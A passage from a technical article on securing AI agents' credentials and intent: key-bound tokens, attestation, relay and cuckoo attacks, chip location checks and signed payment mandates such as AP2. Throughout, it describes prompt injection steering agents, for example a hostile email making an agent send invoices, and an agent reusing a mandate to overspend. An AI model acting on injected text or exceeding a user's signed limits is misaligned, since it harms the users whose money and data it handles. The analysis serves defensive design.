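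*RFC 9421*, by Backman, Richer and Sporny, defines HTTP Message Signatures, which let the signer choose which parts of a message to sign. To cover the body, the client adds a hash of it to the headers and signs the hash. The service must then check both the signature and that the hash matches the body it received. Otherwise, an attacker could replace the body and leave the hash unchanged.

This flexibility can also lead to mistakes. An attacker can change any part that the signature does not cover, and a signature that covered nothing would be valid for any message. Backman and colleagues therefore require anyone who adopts the method to specify which parts a client must sign. They also warn that a valid signature does not prove that the right party made it, so the service has to check whose key made it.

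Signing the request body would not have protected the invoices. It stops someone from altering a request between the agent and the service, but in the inbox example nobody does that. The agent writes the stranger's address into the request and then signs it. The signature would be more useful afterwards, because investigators could establish which request was signed with the agent's key.

### Certificates and browser sessions

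A client can also prove possession of a key when it opens an encrypted connection. Websites already present a certificate then to show who they are. *RFC 8705*, by Campbell, Bradley and colleagues, describes a scheme in which the client presents one too, and the server that issues the token ties it to the client's certificate. A service accepts the token only over a connection on which the client has proved that it holds the certificate's private key.

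This works best between company servers. A browser typically interrupts its user with a menu of certificates when a site asks for one. Many companies also end the encrypted connection at a separate machine that distributes traffic, and that machine then has to pass on the certificate details securely. Campbell and colleagues do not specify how. Changing the certificate also invalidates the client's existing tokens, so the client has to request new ones.

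Agents that work in a user's browser need a different solution because they rely on session cookies. *Device Bound Session Credentials* (2025), a draft from W3C, the web's main standards body, ties a login session to a key on the user's device. The browser creates the key when the session begins, if possible in a security chip that does not export it. The site then issues short-lived cookies, and the browser must sign a challenge from the site with the key to get a new one.

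The browser does not sign ordinary requests, so a thief can use a copied cookie until it expires but cannot renew it. FIDO Alliance's *DBSC DPOP as complementary technologies to FIDO authentication* (2025) pairs the two methods, with device-bound sessions protecting browser cookies and DPoP protecting OAuth grants.

| Method | What the client signs | Protection for the request body |
|---|---|---|
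| DPoP | A new proof for every request | Only the encrypted connection |
| Certificate-bound token | Part of the exchange that opens a connection | Only the encrypted connection |
| HTTP Message Signatures | The parts of each request that the service specifies | The signature, if it covers a hash of the body |
| Device-bound session | A challenge when the cookie needs renewing | Only the encrypted connection |

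The draft's editors considered building on WebAuthn, the web standard for signing in with passkeys, but WebAuthn keys are meant to be used with "explicit user intent". A session key has to work silently, since few people would accept a prompt every few minutes. Like the passive car key, it therefore provides no evidence that its owner has just decided anything.

### Adoption and costs in 2026

Device-bound sessions reached many browsers in 2026. *Protecting Cookies with Device Bound Session Credentials* (Ackerman, Rubery and Ehinger, 2026) announced them in April for Windows users of Chrome 146, with macOS to follow, though Rubery's *Device Bound Session Credentials now available on Windows* gives the version as Chrome 145. At the end of May, they became the default for users of Google's office software with Chrome on Windows (Google, *Prevent account takeovers with Device Bound Session Credentials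 (DBSC)*, 2026). Other websites have to add support themselves, so a browser that supports device-bound sessions will often be unable to use them.

Ackerman and colleagues report "a significant reduction in session theft" for protected sessions. A reduction is believable because a copied cookie soon stops working. But they give no figure or comparison group, so nobody outside Google can tell how large the benefit was or whether thieves moved on to unprotected accounts.

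The drawbacks are better documented, at least for one company. In *Everything I learned shipping Device Bound Session Credentials*, Helme describes introducing these credentials at Report URI, a web service. Renewing a cookie takes two round trips, and one renewal that Helme traced took 1,235 milliseconds. If a cookie lasted ten minutes, renewing it would take about 0.2% of that time, and only requests that needed the new cookie would have to wait.

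Mistakes in the surrounding software caused more trouble than the delay. While one renewal was under way, the browser sent another request with the old cookie, which was still the only one it had. Report URI's system treated the mismatch as theft and logged the user out. The fault rarely appeared on a developer's machine, where a renewal took a couple of milliseconds. Helme fixed it by accepting the previous cookie until it would have expired anyway.

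A different fault removed the protection without anyone noticing. Just after login, two processes saved the session's data at the same time, and one overwrote the record of the device's key. The system found no key, so it treated the browser as one that did not support device-bound sessions and accepted the ordinary cookie, which is a bearer token. This fallback is sensible because it avoids locking out people whose browsers lack the feature, but it also removes the protection when a key record is lost.

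DPoP has a similar weakness. A service that does not support DPoP will probably accept a key-bound token as an ordinary bearer token, as Fett and colleagues acknowledge. This helps companies upgrade gradually, but a stolen token still works on any service that has not been upgraded. There is little evidence of how widely DPoP is used. Semicolony's glossary entry *Demonstrating Proof of Possession* lists among DPoP's users an open-banking standard and the identity companies Auth0 and Okta, which offer it alongside bearer tokens.

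HTTP Message Signatures apply more directly to agents, because an internet standards group is adapting them so that automated visitors can identify themselves to websites. IETF's *HTTP Message Signatures for Bots* (2026) sets out how a site finds the public key for checking a bot's signature. In August, this working-group draft replaced an individual proposal, Meunier and Major's *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (2026). Some companies already use signatures without waiting for the final standard. Elimelech's *web-bot-auth* (2026) reports that OpenAI signs its Operator agent's requests and that Cloudflare, Amazon's cloud service and Vercel check such signatures.

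These signatures could address Amazon's complaint that Meta's Muse does not identify itself. Meta might not want to use them, since a site that can reliably recognise an agent can also block it. The signatures also would not make the customer's wishes any clearer, because they identify the agent's operator.

### Four ways to misuse an agent's token

Suppose an agent uses DPoP, the service enforces it, and each proof has to include a recent value from the service. Whether this prevents misuse depends on what the attacker has.

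| What happens | Does DPoP stop it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Someone copies the token from a log | Yes | The thief cannot sign a new proof without the private key |
| Someone copies both the token and the private key | No | The thief can sign valid proofs on any machine |
| A hostile email steers the agent, which signs on its own machine | No | The correct key signs a request that the user does not want |
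| An intruder makes requests through the running agent | No, but the access depends on the agent | The intruder can obtain signatures without learning the key |

Fett and colleagues designed DPoP mainly to make leaked or stolen tokens, such as one exposed in the log, useless. Even if the log also contained an old proof, the service would reject it once the proof had expired or if the service had already recorded its unique number.

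Where the client stores the key determines whether a thief can copy it. If the key is in the same settings file as the token, anyone who copies the file gets both. A security chip can prevent this by signing on request without releasing the key. Ackerman and colleagues argue that software alone cannot reliably stop malware from copying cookies, because the malware can read the files and memory where the browser keeps them. The same reasoning applies to a key in an ordinary file. For clients without a security chip, Backman and colleagues suggest changing keys regularly to limit how long a stolen one remains useful.

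A chip does not stop an intruder inside the running client from requesting signatures while the client is online and using them from another computer. Fett and colleagues consider malicious code in a web page and conclude that "there is most likely no feasible defense against this threat" at the level where DPoP works, other than keeping such code out. W3C also says its draft will not prevent attacks by an attacker present on the user's device.

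This closely resembles a relay attack on a car. The intruder's computer replaces the device beside the door, while the key stays where its owner left it and answers each new challenge correctly. The access ends when the intruder loses contact with the key. That may be too late, as with a car whose engine is already running, because payments already made are not reversed when the signatures stop.

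The steered agent also gives a fresh, correct answer for the wrong person, even though no intruder is on its machine. The stranger supplies the purpose, and the agent writes and signs the request. More frequent challenges would not help, because the agent would answer all of them.

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *AgentDID* that confirming an agent's identity is not enough, because a genuine agent may misstate its abilities or condition to another agent. In their research system, the agent must answer a challenge with both a signature and evidence about its current state, such as its context and workload. In tests on a public trial version of the Ethereum blockchain, delays stayed within seconds and fees below one US dollar.

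That may be acceptable before two agents start a long job together, but it would be slow before every small action. The check also isn't designed to prevent prompt injection. A steered agent may have all the abilities it claims and report its workload accurately while working towards a stranger's goal. Hardware attestation, a signed statement about what software is running, has a similar limitation.

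### Keeping credentials away from the agent

An agent can use a token without seeing it. Surapani and colleagues point out that the model choosing an action and the software holding the credentials may be separate. A credential proxy enforces this separation. The agent sends its request to the proxy without a credential, and the proxy adds the token or signature and forwards the request.

If the agent does not hold its token, a hostile email cannot persuade the agent to reveal it, and a copy of the agent's conversation or settings will not contain it. Meta's description of Muse suggests a similar arrangement.

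The proxy does not stop the agent from asking for the wrong thing. If it adds a valid token to every request it receives, it becomes another confused deputy, and the invoices still go out. It can prevent some misuse if it also applies its own rules, such as contacting only services on a list. Those rules have to be outside the agent's control, or a steered agent could change them.

A proxy also gathers credentials in one place. If it serves hundreds of customers, a break-in could expose all their credentials, as the Salesloft Drift thefts showed for a supplier's store of tokens. Keeping the keys in secure hardware would prevent copying, but an intruder who controlled the proxy could still use it to sign requests. Giving each customer a separate proxy would limit the damage but would mean more systems to maintain.

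### Shorter lives and narrower permissions

Shorter token lifetimes give a thief less time to use a stolen token. If a token lasts for time L and the thief copies it at a random moment, it remains valid for another L/2 on average, which is 30 minutes for a one-hour token and two and a half minutes for a five-minute one.

Tokens that expire within minutes are most useful against thieves who don't use them right away. Ackerman and colleagues report that criminals often bundle and sell access to stolen accounts, and such short-lived tokens are hard to sell. But a thief whose program makes ten requests a second could still make 1,500 in two and a half minutes.

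Agents often need to renew tokens because a long task can outlast the first one. South notes that the software then needs a secure way to refresh its access, and the owner needs a way to cancel that access promptly. OAuth clients usually refresh access with a second, longer-lasting credential called a refresh token, which is more valuable to a thief. DPoP ties the refresh token to the client's key if the client has no login credentials of its own. Clients with their own credentials must already use them when they renew.

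A short token lifetime does almost nothing against a steered agent, because the agent reads the hostile email and acts on it while its token is valid. Narrow permissions restrict both a steered agent and a thief, and a read-only token would have helped in the inbox example. A €50 limit on a payment token would cap the loss from a single misuse, but the total would need a limit too, or an attacker could make many small payments.

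As with Hardy's capabilities, it is difficult to choose the permissions before the task begins. South considers choosing them in advance at odds with giving a flexible agent only the access it needs. Permissions can also be harmful in combination, as in ShadowLeak, and Surapani and colleagues list limiting such accumulated access among the main unsolved problems.

### The case for using keys anyway

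These measures are worthwhile even though they cannot establish intent. Tying tokens to keys makes copying harder, as replacing a weak cipher in a car key does, although it does not stop a relay. W3C expects that malware forced to act on the victim's own device will be easier to detect and stop, which seems right for a device whose owner monitors it. An intruder's requests would be harder to pick out on a server where an agent already makes thousands an hour.

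Keys also make other protections more reliable. A service cannot enforce an agent's spending limit if anyone with a copied token can pose as that agent. A signed mandate, which records what a user has allowed, likewise depends on keys that strangers cannot copy.

The main risk is that a company will treat a valid signature as proof of approval. Fett and colleagues warn that a DPoP proof alone is not enough to decide on access. A company that relies on the signature anyway may investigate a disputed payment less carefully, much as an insurer might investigate a car theft less carefully if the car's log shows that a valid key was used.

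Most companies should probably narrow their agents' permissions first. This needs no new cryptography, and it limits the harm that a thief, an intruder or a steered agent can do. Key-bound tokens are the next step wherever the services an agent uses will enforce them, starting with tokens that can be used to move money or open many customers' records.

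## Can a remote system tell which machine or place an agent runs in?

Measuring the distance to the key is a car's best defence against relay attacks, but measuring the distance to an agent does little to establish the agent's authority. An agent normally runs in a data centre, perhaps on a different continent from its user. A mail service could use the distance to estimate where the computer is, but not to identify who set the agent's task.

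The machine and its location can matter for other reasons. A hospital may want to send patient records only to a server running approved software. A bank may have to show its regulator that its agent runs the model version an auditor examined. A government may want to know whether an AI chip is still in the country where its maker sold it. For the hospital and the bank, the usual tool is attestation, a report signed by a machine's hardware of the software running on it.

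### A signed measurement

An ordinary signing key does not show which machine or place an agent runs in, because the software can change while the key stays the same. If an operator swaps the audited model for another or disables a safety filter, the agent's records can still carry valid signatures (*Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, 2026).

Parno (2008), in *Bootstrapping Trust in a “Trusted” Platform*, describes how attestation works on a computer with a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip with its own key pair and a small protected memory:

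1. As the computer loads each program, it computes a hash of the program and records it in the chip. These hashes are called measurements.
2. A remote verifier sends a random number as a challenge.
3. The chip signs the random number together with the measurements, using its private key.
4. The verifier checks the signature. A certificate from the manufacturer confirms that the key belongs to a genuine chip.
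5. The verifier compares the measurements with those of software it trusts, then decides whether to send any secrets.

The random number prevents anyone from reusing an old report, just as it prevents reuse of a car key's old reply. Many newer processors can attest to a single protected area, called a trusted execution environment, instead of the whole computer. Forough, Kogias and Haddadi (2026) explain in *When Agents Handle Secrets* that such an area shields an agent's data and credentials even from the cloud company's system software.

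### The cuckoo attack

The manufacturer's certificate shows that the signing key belongs to some genuine chip, but not that the chip is in the computer the verifier means to check. Suppose malware has infected Alice's laptop. When she asks the laptop to attest to its software, the malware forwards her challenge to the attacker's computer, which runs exactly the approved programs. That computer's chip signs an accurate report of the software running there, and the malware passes the report back to Alice. She concludes that her laptop is safe and types in her password.

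Parno named this the cuckoo attack. It is a relay, because the challenge and the answer pass unchanged between an honest verifier and a genuine chip. But the chip is not the one in Alice's laptop, whereas a relay on a car reaches the car's own key, which is just too far away. A car would reject any other key because it shares a secret with its own key. Alice could likewise reject the report, without timing the response, if she knew the public key of her laptop's chip.

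*Misbinding Attacks on Secure Device Pairing and Bootstrapping* (2019) describes a proposal in which the verifier checks first that a genuine security module exists, then that it is inside this particular device. Ordinary attestation covers only the first check. For the second, Parno considered having manufacturers print a fingerprint of the module's key on the computer's case, as a barcode that the user could photograph. On a public computer, however, an attacker could cover the barcode with another. A special port connected directly to the module would avoid this, but hardware makers would have to agree on one.

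Distance bounding did not work with the TPMs of 2008 because they took half a second or more to sign, and the time varied. Light can circle the Earth nearly four times in half a second. *On the Root of Trust Identification Problem* (2020) found that newer hardware was faster, but its signing times still varied too much for protocols that tolerate errors of only a few nanoseconds. Distance also does not identify a device when several are within range, and a data centre may have thousands of machines in one building.

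Cutting the laptop off from the network would not be enough either. The attacker has physical access to the second computer, so they may be able to extract its chip's private key and give the malware a copy. The malware could then produce reports without a relay.

### Relays in encrypted connections

A customer connects to an attested agent in the cloud through TLS, the standard encryption for web traffic. The customer needs to know that the machine that produced the signed report is also the one at the other end of the connection. Designers therefore include something specific to the connection in the report, such as a random number from the customer's software or the server's public key.

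Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026), in *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, analysed seven designs in which the server sends its attestation report during the handshake, the opening exchange where the two sides agree on encryption keys. They used ProVerif, a program that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for possible attacks, and found that all seven allowed an attacker to pass off another machine's report as the server's.

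TLS creates its keys in stages, and the designs differed in how far they tied the report to those keys. The results appear most clearly in the draft's first version, Sardar (2026), *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697 of CVSS 7.5)*.

| What the report includes | Tied to the first shared secret? | Tied to the handshake key? | Tied to the key that protects the data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random number, the server's public key, or both | No | No | No |
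| A value that both sides derive early in the handshake, alone or with the above | Yes | No | No |
| The researchers' own proposal for the handshake | Yes | Yes | No |

The last column matters most to the customer, because that key encrypts the customer's data. A report sent during the handshake can't include the key, because the two sides compute it only near the end.

The proposed remedy is to attest after the handshake and include in the report a value derived from the connection's keys. An attacker in the middle has one connection to the customer and another to the genuine machine, with different keys, so a report made for one does not match the other. IETF's *Application Layer Attestation* (2026) describes a version of this. Sardar believes it can achieve the binding in the last column, but the table covers only methods that work during the handshake.

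The severity of the weakness depends on how easily an attacker can obtain a temporary private key from the genuine machine, since the analysis assumes that one has leaked. Sardar and colleagues argue that this can happen without physical access, for example through faulty software or poor random numbers. Under the assumptions of *TEE Anchor* (2026), however, such a leak requires a physical attack. That paper considers designs robust if they tie the report to data such as the server's certificate. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) uses a new public value that the server generates for each connection, but Sardar and colleagues maintain that only a secret shared by both ends can prevent a relay.

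Their September draft lists 14 published security notices, some rated critical, although three cover the same flaw in one product, Cocos AI. That month, the company Privasys moved two of its software libraries to attestation after the handshake. Attesting after the handshake seems the sensible choice for agents even if leaks are rare, because a long-running agent needs repeated attestation anyway.

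*PRA-TLS* (2026) adds a check that two protected programs are running on the same machine. One receives the customer's challenge, and the other helps produce the report. Each derives a secret key from the hardware, and the keys match only if the hardware is the same. If an attacker relays the challenge to a different machine, the second program encrypts the random number under a key that the first cannot reproduce, so the check fails.

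### Whose building is the machine in?

A report from the right machine can still mislead if the owner has tampered with the machine. In *Proof of Cloud*, Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025) note that chip makers do not promise protection against someone who physically interferes with a running computer's memory connections, which researchers have done for under $1,000. The customer therefore has reason to care whether the machine is in a guarded data centre or a stranger's garage, but an ordinary report does not show which.

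Their system requires a second signed statement, from a TPM that the cloud provider has certified. It checks this statement against the processor's report to confirm that both come from the same physical machine. They built it on Google's cloud with Intel processors. The system identifies which company has custody of the machine but doesn't measure distance. The customer must still trust that company. The researchers justify this trust by arguing that a cloud provider caught tampering with its own machines would lose more than it gained.

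### An attested agent that reads a hostile email

Several proposals in 2026 apply attestation to agents. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) considers a developer who claims that an agent uses a guardrail, a program that checks for unsafe requests or replies. The developer runs the guardrail and the agent's software in a protected area. Each reply comes with a report containing a measurement of the guardrail code and a hash of the user's message and the reply, so the user can confirm that the guardrail ran.

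In tests, verification caught all 10 attempts to change the guardrail's code and all 200 attempts to alter a report or a reply. Responses took 34% longer on average. The rented server cost about 18 times as much as a basic one, but still only 19 cents an hour. The language models ran on outside services, so the report covered the software that called them but not the models.

A guardrail can run exactly as promised and still miss unsafe content. One that Jin and colleagues tested caught only 54% of it. They warn that a dishonest developer could also study the public guardrail and find ways around it, so nobody should advertise proof that the guardrail ran as proof of safety.

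Nguyen and Husain (2026), in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, measured more directly what attestation adds. In a simulation, they attacked agents built with five language models, running most attacks 75 times. Their attestation step checks an agent's model, its standing instructions and a chosen tool against approved versions.

| Attack | Stopped before adding attestation | Stopped with attestation |
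|---|---|---|
| Someone replaces the model | 0% | 100% |
| Someone replaces a tool | 81% | 100% |
| Someone replaces the agent's standing instructions | 27% | 100% |
| Prompt injection | 52% | 52% |

The 52% reflects the models' own resistance, which ranged from 0% for two models to 93% for another. All five were older models, such as GPT-4o-mini, so the figure is a poor guide to current agents. The 100% figures depend on accurate reports. The simulation's reports were not signed by hardware, and the researchers acknowledge that a compromised host could supply false reports.

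Attestation had no effect on prompt injection because a hostile email does not alter the software, and this would still be true with newer models and real hardware. In the earlier inbox example, the agent's measurements would be the same before and after it read the stranger's message. Adding the email to the measurements would not help, because the verifier has no list of approved emails to compare it with.

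Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) argue in *AI Identity* that verifying what an agent is "cannot guarantee what it will do", partly because the same model can respond differently to the same input. Attestation is still useful when a customer distrusts the cloud operator or needs proof of which model ran. Forough and colleagues found that several of the hardware components are mature enough for specific uses, but they found no widely established system that combines them to protect a whole agent.

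### A phone beside the computer

Checking that two devices are close together is more useful for logging in, because the same person should be at both. A person logging in on a computer with a passkey stored on their phone can use the phone to scan a code on the computer's screen. The phone then broadcasts a short Bluetooth message, which the computer must receive before the login can continue. Most of the remaining exchange can travel over the internet.

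The Bluetooth message stops a criminal from starting a login on their own computer and sending the code to someone in another city, who might scan it thinking they were logging in themselves. The login fails because the criminal's computer is out of the phone's range. The computer only checks that the message arrives, not how long it takes, so in principle someone could relay the message too. They would need equipment near the victim, which makes it much harder to attack thousands of people from far away.

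The check can also block an agent whose user wants it to log in. An agent working through a browser in a data centre cannot complete this kind of login because the user's phone is too far away. An agent in the user's own browser can work in the session once the user has logged in, but the phone's presence at login is no evidence that the user wants what the agent does an hour later.

### Where is the chip?

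The closest equivalent to a car measuring the distance to its key is a proposal for enforcing export controls on advanced AI chips. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes how servers at known locations, called landmarks, would send challenges to a chip and time its answers. Each delay would be used to estimate the chip's distance from one server, and combining estimates from several servers would narrow down its location.

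The calculation is the same as for a car key, but over much longer distances. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond. The signal has to travel both ways, so each millisecond between challenge and answer adds 100 kilometres to the chip's maximum distance. If the answer arrives after 10 milliseconds, the chip is within 1,000 kilometres. Radio signals through air or space travel at about 300 kilometres per millisecond, so the limit is 1,500 kilometres if part of the route might not be fibre. The chip is usually closer than the limit, because cables rarely run straight and network equipment adds delay.

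*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calls the method "relatively low precision", but that may be enough. Suppose an exporter has sold a chip to a company in Singapore. If the chip answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it cannot be on the Chinese island of Hainan, nearly 2,000 kilometres away, or on the Chinese mainland. An equally fast answer to a server in Hong Kong would not rule out the mainland, because Shenzhen is just across the border.

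As with a car key, delaying the answers only makes the chip seem farther away. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) notes that advanced chips already have unique cryptographic identifiers, so a landmark can identify the chip that answers, and a cuckoo attack with another chip would fail. The method still depends on the chip's key staying secret. If someone copied the key to a computer near the landmark, that computer could answer for a chip on another continent.

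As of September 2026, the method still needed a secure firmware update from chip makers and a network of trusted landmark servers near major data centres. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimated in June 2025 that it would take two to four years. The US Chip Security Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved unanimously in March 2026, would require location checks on exported advanced chips, though not necessarily by timing. Even a working check would locate only the chip, and a customer in another country could still rent time on it over the internet.

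## Can the owner's intent be put into a signed message?

Attestation can show a bank which software an agent runs, but not what the user asked the agent to do. Several payment companies therefore want users to sign their instructions. The signed record, called a mandate, states what the user has allowed the agent to do, with limits such as price, payee and expiry. Shops and banks can check a purchase against these limits before they accept it.

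Suppose a user tells an agent to buy one pair of size 42 running shoes for at most €120, before Friday. The user then goes to work and won't be available to approve the purchase.

### What the user signs

Google announced its Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025. The *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* describes a version in which the user signs two mandates. The checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy, and the payment mandate covers how much it may pay and to whom. The merchant receives the checkout mandate and the payment companies receive the payment mandate, so neither learns more than it needs.

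If the user will be away, both begin as *open* mandates, which set limits without naming a final purchase:

1. The agent drafts the two open mandates from the user's request.
2. A *trusted surface*, a screen controlled by ordinary software and not by a language model, shows them to the user. If the user approves, for instance with a fingerprint, it signs them. Both mandates contain the agent's public key, so nobody without the matching private key can use them.
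3. The agent chooses shoes and fills a cart. The merchant signs a description of the cart and its price.
4. The agent signs two *closed* mandates, one for this cart and one for this payment. Both contain the same hash of the merchant's signed description.
5. The agent sends the payment mandates to the credential provider, such as a digital wallet, which checks them and issues a payment token.
6. The agent sends the token and the checkout mandates to the merchant, which checks them and starts the payment.

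The hash ties the payment to the cart. If anyone adds an item or raises the price by a cent, the description's hash changes and no longer matches the mandates.

| Who checks | What they check |
|---|---|
| Merchant | The signatures are valid, the cart is the one it signed, and the items and shop are on the user's lists |
| Credential provider and, where it takes part, the card network | The signatures are valid, and the amount, payee, card and date are within the user's limits |
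| Merchant's payment processor | The payment token is for this cart |

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires ordinary code to make all these checks, even if a company uses a language model to talk to the agent. If the user is present, the procedure is simpler, because the user sees the final cart and approves the closed mandates directly.

### Turning a request into limits

Software cannot check "running shoes, size 42" as written. AP2's standard limit on products is a list of acceptable product codes, with a quantity. In the documentation's example, the code for a women's trainer includes the size, so the agent could enforce size 42 by listing only codes for that size. But the agent has to find suitable shoes before the user signs, so a better pair that goes on sale on Wednesday would not be on the list. Developers can define new kinds of limit, such as one for size alone, but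 a merchant whose software does not recognise a limit must refuse the purchase.

The price limit can also be misread. The documentation defines the limit for a single payment as a whole number of cents, so €120 becomes 12,000. But its own example gives a maximum of 100.50, and the limit for a series of payments appears to use whole currency units. An agent that wrote 120 could spend no more than €1.20, and a credential provider that read 12,000 as euros would allow a price a hundred times too high. This is probably a slip in a draft, but a signature only protects the number from being changed and doesn't establish its unit.

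"Before Friday" is harder still to express, because AP2 can restrict the date of payment but has no standard limit for delivery. If a user needs the shoes for a race on Saturday, a mandate that limits only the payment date would still let the agent pay on Thursday night for shoes that arrive the following week.

The user also named no shops, so the agent has to propose some. Suppose the signed mandates list five shoes from three shops, all in size 42, with a limit of 12,000 cents and payment by Thursday.

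### Four tests of the shoe mandate

The first test is whether a signed mandate can be reused. A thief who copies the open mandates cannot use them without the agent's private key, and a copied closed mandate does not match any other cart. The agent itself is harder to stop, because it can sign new closed mandates for a second pair at another shop, and each shop sees only one valid purchase. AP2 forbids this and relies on ordinary code around the language model to prevent it. Payment companies are also allowed, but not required, to reject overlapping mandates. If nobody keeps track, the agent can spend €240 or more despite the €120 limit.

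*Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols* (2026), by Lan and colleagues, examines this weakness and a related one, in which someone uses a mandate outside the transaction it was meant for. Their system ties each mandate to its context and marks it as spent after one use. They removed each protection and found that the two prevent different failures, so a payment system needs both. *Free-Riding the Agentic Web* (2026) reports close parallels in x402, another payment protocol, so the problem is not limited to Google's design.

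Keeping track of mandates need not take much storage. Lan and colleagues report that how much data a checker must store depends on the largest number of mandates in use at once, not on the total it has ever received. For example, a company that receives 100 mandates a second, each valid for five minutes, needs about 30,000 records. If each mandate lasts 30 days, it needs about 259 million records, which take up only about 8 gigabytes at 32 bytes each.

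The record must also work when two requests arrive together. *Provable Authority*, a white paper from the company ChainIT (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026), points out that both requests may be checked against the same remaining balance before either payment reduces it. The system it describes reserves the money before it authorises a payment, so none is left for the second request.

In the second test, a steered agent tries to pay a stranger. It cannot alter the list of payees the user signed, so the credential provider refuses the payment. AP2 does not require this list, and if the user had allowed any shop, the credential provider would have had nothing to compare the payee with.

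In the third test, the price is €129. The credential provider compares 12,900 cents with the limit of 12,000 and refuses. The merchant may never see the user's price limit, and the credential provider may never see what is in the cart, so the hash has to connect their decisions. *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026), which tests such protocols against 18 security properties, warns that every step can be valid while the parties refer to different terms or identities. The analysis covers written specifications, so it does not show how often this happens in running systems.

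Finally, suppose one shop's product page contains text that misleads the agent into ranking a badly made €119 shoe above the other four, so the agent buys it. The shoe and the shop are on the user's lists, the price is under the limit, the payment is on time and the mandate has not been used before. The shop's signature correctly confirms that it offered this shoe.

| Test | Outcome | Reason |
|---|---|---|
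| The agent uses the mandate for a second pair | Depends on the companies involved | The agent's own code should prevent it, and payment companies may |
| The agent tries to pay a stranger | Refused | The payee is not on the signed list |
| The shoes cost €129 | Refused | The amount is above the signed limit |
| A misleading page leads the agent to a poor shoe | Accepted | No check covers why the agent chose it |

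AP2's designers expected the last result. They assume that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, and they list poor purchases by a misled agent as a threat. They argue that the limits keep the damage small.

### Misleading the agent before the user signs

A hostile page can also influence the mandate, because the agent drafts it. If the page leads the agent to list only poor shoes, the trusted surface will display that list accurately and the user may well approve it. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026) makes the general point that mandates protect the execution of a purchase but not the reasoning behind it. It studies such attacks on a four-agent shopping system built on the version of AP2 in which the user is present, so having a person approve the final cart does not remove the problem. The title of a later paper on the same kind of attack, *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*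 (2026), makes the same point.

*Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest security study of AP2 so far and covers version 0.2. It considers four kinds of attacker and eleven places where they could attack, including the messages between agents. Its five demonstrations cover all eight threats it rates as high-risk, and it also describes ways to reduce them. Version 0.2 fixed some replay and prompt-injection problems from the first version, but its new features needed fresh analysis. The researchers had to build a test system because no complete public deployment of AP2 was available. The demonstrations therefore show which attacks the design allows, but there is no evidence yet about how often criminals try them.

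### Mastercard's and Visa's approaches

Mastercard worked with Google to develop Verifiable Intent, a record of the user's permission that can be used with AP2 but does not depend on it. The draft specification, Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent* (2026), sets out a chain of three signatures for purchases an agent makes while its user is away.

| Who signs | What the signature covers | How long it lasts |
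|---|---|---|
| The card's provider | The link between the user and a key on their device | About a year |
| The user's device | The limits on the agent | From 24 hours to 30 days |
| The agent | The final cart and payment | About five minutes |

If the user is present, their device signs the final purchase and the agent only forwards it. That signature lasts about 15 minutes.

Mastercard's announcement, *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product* (Fourez, 2026), mentions buying an item "in the right size" as a task for an agent. But the draft has software enforce only the amount, payee and merchant, and treats size, colour and brand as background information. In the shoe example, software would stop a €129 purchase but might let a size 41 through, unless the shop's product codes distinguish sizes and someone compares the codes.

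Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, published in October 2025, helps a shop tell whether the software visiting it is an approved agent or an unknown bot. It uses HTTP Message Signatures that cover the shop's address, the time and a unique number, and indicate whether the agent is browsing or paying. The agent can also pass on details that help the shop recognise a returning customer. The protocol does not include a user-signed price limit, because Visa handles spending limits elsewhere in its payment system. In the shoe example, the shop could use the protocol to identify the agent, but not to check what the agent had permission to buy.

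The three are complementary, and a shop could use Visa's protocol to admit an agent and AP2 to check its purchase. The FIDO Alliance (2026), the industry body behind passkeys, announced in April that it would draw on AP2 and Verifiable Intent to develop common specifications, so details such as the treatment of size may still change. It says members from Visa and Mastercard chair its payments group.

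### Tokens that can only be narrowed

AP2 does not yet cover what happens when one shopping agent passes the job to another. The second agent could receive more authority than the task needs. An older kind of token prevents recipients from widening its permissions. Arnar Birgisson and colleagues introduced one version, macaroons, in 2014.

A macaroon uses a keyed hash, H, which only someone with the right key can compute. The service that issues the token has a secret key K, and each result becomes the key for the next step:

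T₀ = H(K, token number)

T₁ = H(T₀, "at most €120")

T₂ = H(T₁, "only at this shop")

The first agent can add the shop condition and pass on T₂ with the text of both conditions. The second agent can add another, such as "only today", by computing T₃ from T₂. To remove the shop condition, it would need T₁, which it cannot work out from T₂. When the service receives the token, it repeats the calculation from K. If anyone has deleted or changed a condition, the result does not match the value it received.

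Only someone who knows K can check a macaroon, and anyone who knows K can also create one. A bank would not want to give every shop that power. Biscuit, a later design, uses public-key signatures instead, so a shop can check a token without being able to issue one. Each part of a Biscuit token contains the public key for checking the next part. Biscuit tokens express their conditions in a small logic language.

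Surapani and colleagues expect authority to shrink in this way as it passes along a well-designed chain of agents. Shrinking authority solves only part of the problem. A steered agent can pass on its token without narrowing it. Limits also apply to each copy separately, so if the first agent gives two helpers copies of a token with a €120 limit, together they can spend €240 unless the service keeps a running total.

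### Research prototypes

*Agentic JWT* (Goswami, 2025) proposes tokens that tie each of an agent's actions to a user intent and, optionally, to one step of an approved workflow. The agent's identity is a hash of its prompt, tools and settings, so the token stops working if someone changes them. A prototype blocked every request in the paper's own set of threats and added less than two milliseconds of delay. That is encouraging for defence against attacks that take an agent outside its workflow. But if the approved step is "choose a shoe and buy it", the token would not stop the agent from buying a poor shoe, because that purchase is within the workflow.

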